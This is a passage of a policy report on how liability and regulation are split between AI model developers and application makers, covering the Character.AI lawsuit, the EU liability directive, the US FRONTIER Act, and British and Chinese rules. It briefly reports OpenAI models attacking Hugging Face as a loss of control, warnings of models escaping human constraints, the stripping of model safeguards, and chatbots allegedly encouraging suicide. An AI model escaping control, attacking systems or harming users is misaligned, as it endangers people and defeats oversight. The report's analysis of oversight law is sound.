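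There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verified cases "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused harm. For example, people have made sexual deepfakes with image generators, but victims and reporters rarely know whether someone had modified the model.

### Why start with upstream developers?

A government could regulate downstream developers directly, require upstream developers to guard against risky modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately. They also recommend that any government regulating upstream developers require them to address such modifications. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if serious risks remained.

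The argument for starting with upstream developers is mainly practical. They are few and well funded, and many already monitor fine-tuning or test how their models perform with added tools. A law could make these practices compulsory and also require developers to vet customers before letting them modify a model, and to leave a margin in their safety assessments for customers' likely improvements. Regulating thousands of downstream developers would take far more inspectors and would be hardest on small firms, which may not know enough about the underlying model to assess it.

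Placing duties on the developer can encourage it to ban modifications altogether, which would protect it from blame and from competition. Monitoring customers also gives the developer a detailed view of their business. If only the developer had duties, a regulator could not act directly against a company that had deliberately removed a model's safeguards. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbade it to do itself.

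The case for placing duties on the developer is much weaker for open-weight models. The developer can test such a model before release but cannot control it afterwards, when only the people who modify it decide how it changes.

Williams and colleagues therefore sketch a narrow rule for downstream developers. It would apply only to those who modify a model the law already covers, and who either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reason to think their modification creates an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer or the use of a large amount of compute. These developers would have to register and then show either that the risk had not risen too far or that they had added adequate protection.

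This test fits the danger better than the EU's rule that a modifier normally takes on a model provider's duties only after using a third of the original model's training compute. The test would cover someone who spent $200 removing a capable model's refusals. But it is vaguer than the EU's rule, since a small company would have to judge for itself what counts as an unacceptable risk. The people most likely to remove safeguards for criminal purposes also would not register.

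### Google's part in the Character.AI case

Courts can also divide responsibility after an injury by considering what each company did in that case. The most detailed American ruling so far on the liability of a model's supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over her teenage son's suicide, and the court let nearly all her claims proceed. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so the ruling shows what a claimant must allege but does not establish what Google did.

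Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had developed its underlying model while working at Google, which had declined for safety reasons to release their earlier chatbot. They left and founded the startup in 2021. Google later supplied the startup with cloud computing, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the startup's technology and brought the founders back.

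Under Florida law, the supplier of a component can be liable if the component is itself defective and causes the injury, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. The court held that Google would not be a supplier merely because the app used technology similar to Google's published research. But it was enough that Garcia alleged Google had contributed technology and intellectual property to the app and provided computing that the app could not have run without. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker had not taken a substantial part in putting them into the car.

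The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to research by Google staff on the dangers of the company's chatbot technology. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against platforms that gave ISIS the same service as everyone else, but Google had allegedly tailored its service to the startup's needs.

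Google disputed this account. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not made the app "or any component part of it". The companies later settled, so no jury decided who was right and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The ruling is a weak precedent for suing an ordinary model developer. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes a "complex history" in which the technology began inside Google, left the company and partly returned. A developer that sells the same API to thousands of customers on standard terms is closer to the platforms in *Taamneh*. It could still be liable if the model were defective, but the claimant would have to distinguish the model's faults from the app's.

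That would have been difficult in Garcia's case. The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its design, not from the ideas its characters expressed. Some alleged defects, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, had little to do with the model. The characters' humanlike manner may have come partly from the model and partly from the app. On negligence, the judge found a possible duty because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control. This reasoning is close to Calabresi's principle, but it depends on who could control the risk, not on who could do so most cheaply.

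Another reason to sue a supplier is that it may be able to pay claims when the company it supplies cannot. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology. Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Garcia's suit had started a wave of others. American bankruptcy law normally halts suits against the bankrupt company, and injured people then compete with its other creditors for what is left. They can usually continue their suits against a solvent co-defendant.

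Google's wealth does not show that it could have prevented the harm. But if a developer never has to pay for harm done through its customers' products, it has little reason to care whether those customers are careful or insured. Some liability for that harm could make developers choose their customers more carefully, provided it depended on something the developer had done or failed to do.

### Companies that make both the model and the application

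In most of the prominent chatbot lawsuits, one company made both the model and the application, so the cases do not test how duties should be split between separate companies. In August 2025, for example, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

A North Carolina couple makes a similar claim against Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot on school laptops contributed to their 13-year-old daughter's plan to take her own life, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. In suits like these, a court can hold the company responsible without deciding whether the fault lay in the model's training or the product's design. A ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT would therefore not settle whether OpenAI is liable when another company's app uses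 the same model.

Hiring offers a clearer example of a court allowing a claim against a software vendor rather than the employers using its product, though not against the developer of an underlying model. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by carrying out part of their hiring. The theory depends on the vendor's role in the decision, so it would be hard to extend to a developer that only supplied a general-purpose model.

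### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make it easier to hold a model's developer liable for some injuries. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI, whether customers download it or use it over the internet.

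Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective. Suppose a talking toy injures a child because the model inside it gives dangerous instructions. The family could claim the full amount from the toymaker or, if the model was defective, from its developer, and the two companies would divide the liability between them. If the toymaker was outside the EU, the family could also sue the importer. The developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the toy's design or in the toymaker's instructions. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

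The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by a CV-screening tool would have no claim under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove such claims against AI companies, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

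Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. The exemption probably protects a university that publishes a model's weights. It is less clear whether it protects a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, and courts will have to decide.

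### What claimants need from upstream

An injured person usually has little evidence beyond the conversation. To trace the harm to the model, she also needs to know which version produced the answer, what instructions and filters the app's maker had added, and whether the developer's tests had revealed the fault. Williams and colleagues consider this lack of information a serious weakness of relying on the courts, because a claimant may be unable to show either that a developer was careless or that its carelessness caused the harm.

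In the United States, plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a judge lets their case proceed, but they need enough facts to get that far. Garcia had an advantage because Google's staff had published some of their concerns. A family suing over a little-known model may find nothing comparable, and a settlement can keep any evidence that emerges later out of public view.

Under the EU directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, though the company can still prove otherwise.

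These rules work best if the evidence exists. A court could, for example, order a model developer to give an injured person the technical documentation it keeps under the AI Act. The app's maker would have to keep its own records of instructions, model versions and conversations. If the app ran a downloaded model, those might be the only records of what happened, because the model's developer would never have seen the conversation.

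## Where have governments outside the EU drawn the line?

The United States, Britain and China divide oversight between models and uses differently. Members of the US Congress have proposed that the federal government oversee how companies develop models, while the states regulate how people use them. Britain has relied on sector regulators, and China's rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public. In 2026 all three governments paid more attention to what happens inside AI companies before release, but by December this had led to little binding law.

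### A federal bargain with the states

The first federal duties on AI models came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress then debated a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025.

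The politics changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill overriding state AI laws. Mythos helped persuade Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June the two released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, to invite comments before introducing a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little.

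Under the draft, developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to publish safety information and report serious incidents if their revenue was above $50 million. Those with revenue above $500 million would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office gives the maximum fine as $1 million a day. In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

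Three definitions determine what the states would lose. A model is "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function", with the values calculated by machine learning from training data. Development means "the acts performed or directed by a developer" on a model before it is deployed. These include choosing the goals of training, changing the weights and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Deploying a model means making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software".

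The states would keep their general laws and common-law remedies, so a parent could still sue a chatbot company for negligence. They would also keep laws on what happens after a company deploys a model, including how it sells a product that contains one. Most of California's SB 53 would therefore no longer apply, but a ban on discriminatory hiring software would. Laws about a finished product are difficult cases when a company can obey them only by changing the model inside it.

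### The dispute over "specifically regulating"

Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, expects courts to apply the ban broadly. No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to override state law. He considers the phrase narrower than "relating to", which would cover almost any law that mentions AI. But it is broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal anti-spam law, which covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. He thinks courts would ask what a state law requires companies to do, whatever its wording.

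Bullock's main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could no longer walk. Federal law stopped states from adding rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, if a state may not tell developers how to train a model, it may not ban the sale of every chatbot that isn't trained the way it wants. Bullock accepts that the meat statute was more broadly worded than the draft. The court also distinguished state bans on butchering horses for food, because they are further removed from what happens inside a slaughterhouse. A rule that kept companion chatbots away from children altogether might survive on similar grounds.

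Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new law on automated decisions, California's law on disclosing training data (AB 2013), and parts of the AI law Texas passed in 2025. He worries more about future state laws, because he expects states to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 than they could in 2026, as models become more capable, and the draft would block many of them. He calls its federal framework the best yet proposed, but concludes the draft would do more harm than good as written.

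*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter *Out of Control*, argues that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". Companies and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands of AI applications a year, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. State laws often use "developer" for anyone who builds an application, whereas the draft would treat most of that work as deployment. The reply concedes that the draft would override parts of AB 2013 and a California privacy rule on training automated decision tools. It also accepts that courts might look at a law's effects, but argues that few state laws would fail that test, because companies can meet most duties at the product level. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also describes the draft as largely preserving state authority over deployment.

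The newsletter is right about the missing word, but the draft defines a model more broadly than the newsletter suggests. The definition covers any set of weights learned from data, including a small program that only ranks CVs, and anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version. The vendor of a hiring tool may therefore be a model developer until it puts the tool on sale. A state could still punish the vendor for selling a discriminatory product, but might not be able to tell it which hiring records to leave out of the training data. Federal duties would not fill this gap, because they begin at 10^26 operations.

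Repairing a model raises a similar problem. If a model is a particular set of weights, retraining a chatbot's model creates a new one, which is developed before it is deployed. A company could therefore argue that no state may order it to retrain a model, even after the model has hurt someone. Few state laws require retraining, so the newsletter's forecast looks sound for most existing laws. Bullock's forecast is more persuasive for future laws that require changes to the model itself.

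Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, rejects the distinction between development and deployment. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that all the core safety work happens during development, and that companies deploying a model cannot fix its bias because they have no access to the weights or training data. These claims are too strong, because a company running an open-weight model has the weights and can fine-tune them, and FoloToy improved its talking bear by adding safeguards to the application.

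ARI has a better argument about evidence. A worker who suspects that a program discriminated against her may need records that only the developer holds. She could still demand them in a lawsuit, because the draft preserves general law, but a state might be unable to make developers keep such records. ARI's own proposal for a federal framework would override state laws only narrowly and conditionally, and would have the government assess developers' safety until a reliable private market for these assessments exists.

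### Idaho's chatbot law on both readings

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act covers anyone who makes a conversational AI service available to the public. According to the newsletter, they must make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools. The Act states that it "shall not create liability for the developer of an AI model" when someone else's chatbot breaks these rules.

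Suppose a small company builds a homework companion on a hosted model. It can make the disclosures with a notice on the screen and provide the account tools in a settings menu. To respond to suicidal thoughts, it can run a classifier over each message, show a crisis line number and end the conversation. Protecting children is harder, because much depends on the tone of the model's replies. But the company can give the model stricter instructions, filter its answers, check ages and limit how long a child can talk to it. None of this requires retraining the model, which the company probably can't do. According to the newsletter's interpretation, the draft would not affect Idaho's law.

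Bullock would ask whether these measures are enough. If only retraining could stop a model from encouraging a distressed child after hours of conversation, the law would in effect regulate model developers as well as operators. OpenAI gave some support to that concern in August 2025, when it said that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. But an operator can respond by ending the conversation sooner. Bullock himself says only that the draft might override laws like Idaho's.

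The narrow reading better fits Idaho's duties as the newsletter describes them. ARI says of children's safety laws that "the only way to comply is to train the model differently", but that does not fit a law that requires notices, protocols and parental tools. A stricter law that required developers to train their models never to encourage self-harm would regulate development on either reading. If a state instead banned any chatbot that ever encouraged self-harm, a company could argue that filters miss some replies and that only better training could bring it close to compliance. Courts might take years to decide such a case, and the draft's ban on state laws would expire after three years.

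### The FRONTIER Act's list of subjects

Obernolte and Trahan soon abandoned the line between development and deployment. They and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

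As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, rules on deployment and use, and laws protecting minors. Idaho's law would survive without a court having to decide whether a filter can substitute for retraining.

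The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases some duties on the computation used to train a model and others on the developer's revenue and AI spending. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when deploying it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. If its revenue were above $5 billion and its spending at least $10 billion, it would have to retain a government-licensed verifier with continuing access to its records.

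Under these thresholds, a company that spends billions on research but has almost no revenue would avoid the framework and the audit. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The bill directs this official to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. The official's inability to lower the thresholds is a serious weakness, because Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

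The bill improves on SB 53 by counting any loss of control over a covered model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted if OpenAI's models were above the compute threshold. But reporting comes too late to prevent an escape. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

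### Fable 5 and emergency powers

Without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up voluntary reviews of models before their release. Bullock explains that the National Security Agency leads the programme, which tests how well a model can attack computer systems. The programme gives the government no power to stop a release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, issuing the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened the model's safeguards. Bullock objects that officials improvised a "de facto licensing regime" from laws written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He takes no position on whether the danger justified the order.

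The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

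In the Fable case, officials would have had to explain how one flaw in the safeguards could lead to harm on that scale. That would have been difficult if, as Anthropic reported, weaker models could perform the same tasks. But the procedure might not have helped Anthropic in time, because the controls lasted 18 days and the Secretary could have taken 30 days to decide after a hearing request. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Still, an order could have been narrower than the June ban, because the bill lets the Secretary restrict particular uses or require a missing safeguard.

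Under the bill, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as ordinary concern about foreign access to sensitive technology. An order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, and it would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with the developer. If the model's weights were open, however, the order could not retrieve copies that strangers had already downloaded.

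*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes a competing bill that would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could order emergency action in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, and developers of the most advanced systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The two bills conflict as introduced, because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only route for such restrictions.

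### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stronger powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and government authority to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

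The waiting period is the clearest example of a duty that rules on deployed applications could not replace, because the new model's only user would be its own developer and the danger would come from what the model helped to build. The waiting period would also apply automatically, whereas an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires an official to find an imminent danger first.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But the waiting period would disadvantage the leading developers most, since they would be the first to have a much stronger model and rivals could catch up while they waited. A revenue or spending threshold would also exempt most small firms. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against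 expensive duties with a low threshold than against the whole plan. Amodei's proposals would still leave American companies waiting while foreign rivals went ahead, unless other governments adopted similar rules.

### Britain's unfinished move towards models

Britain began with one of the clearest commitments to overseeing how AI is used. In a white paper of March 2023, the government said it would not assign risk levels to whole technologies. It gave existing regulators five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to apply in their own fields, and did not create a new AI law or regulator. For example, it said a chatbot answering customers of an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

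The government qualified this position less than a year later, in its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper. It accepted that regulating one context at a time might miss risks from highly capable general-purpose models. A model could cause harm across several sectors, and few existing rules applied to its developer. The response made a case for binding duties on developers of such models, but the government wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

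The UK set up the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after release. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop them from releasing a model. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, but its government did not introduce a bill in 2025.

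In 2026 Britain shifted its emphasis to international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

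Britain has a practical reason for this order. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law would have limited power over training abroad. But the EU applies its model rules to any company that sells in its market, and Britain could do the same. Developers might then release some models later in Britain, or not at all. Waiting for a compact avoids that risk but leaves open the gap Britain identified in 2024.

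### China's public-service trigger

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that use the technology to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The rules therefore do not cover a bank's internal coding assistant or a model that its developer is still testing.

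Offering a service to the public triggers the duties, but some of them concern training. A provider must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Providers that find unlawful output must stop it and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. Authorities can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply.

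A more specific technical document, which regulators published in 2024, tells providers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. A company that builds on somebody else's base model should use one that has been through registration. A model's developer therefore has a reason to seek approval even if other companies run all the public services. These rules apply because of how a model is used, but they also impose detailed requirements on the model itself. The tests were designed largely to control a service's output and are less suited to detecting whether a model could break into a computer during training.

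Chinese policy documents have since given more attention to that kind of danger. A voluntary safety framework updated in September 2025 discussed the risk of losing control of AI. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

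Standards for the whole life cycle could close the exemption for models still in development if the standards are binding and cover internal testing, but the announcement does not yet show that they will meet these conditions. China also had not stopped its companies from releasing powerful open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the day after the planning agency spoke.

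### Trigger, duty-bearer, timing and remedy

| Regime | Trigger | Who has duties | When they begin | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Generality; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Model developer | Release, or during training for the most capable models | Fines, required changes, withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk applications | Listed uses | Provider and deployer | Sale or use, from December 2027 | Fines, correction, withdrawal |
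| California's SB 53 | Compute; heavier duties by revenue | Model developer | Before release for some duties | Disclosure, civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compute; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Model developer | Before release for some duties | Audits, fines, emergency suspension |
| US voluntary reviews | Developer's agreement | Nobody | Before wider release | None |
| Fable 5 export controls | Foreign nationals' access to one model | Anthropic | Three days after release | Loss of access |
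| Britain | Use in a regulator's field | Mostly companies selling or using applications | Usually sale or use | Existing regulators' powers |
| China's 2023 rules | Generative AI service for the public | Service provider | Before launch | Correction, suspension |

The differences in timing matter most for a model that its developer uses only internally. British sector rules would rarely apply to it, and China's 2023 rules exempt it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use but gives the state no power to suspend that use. The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government that power, though only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
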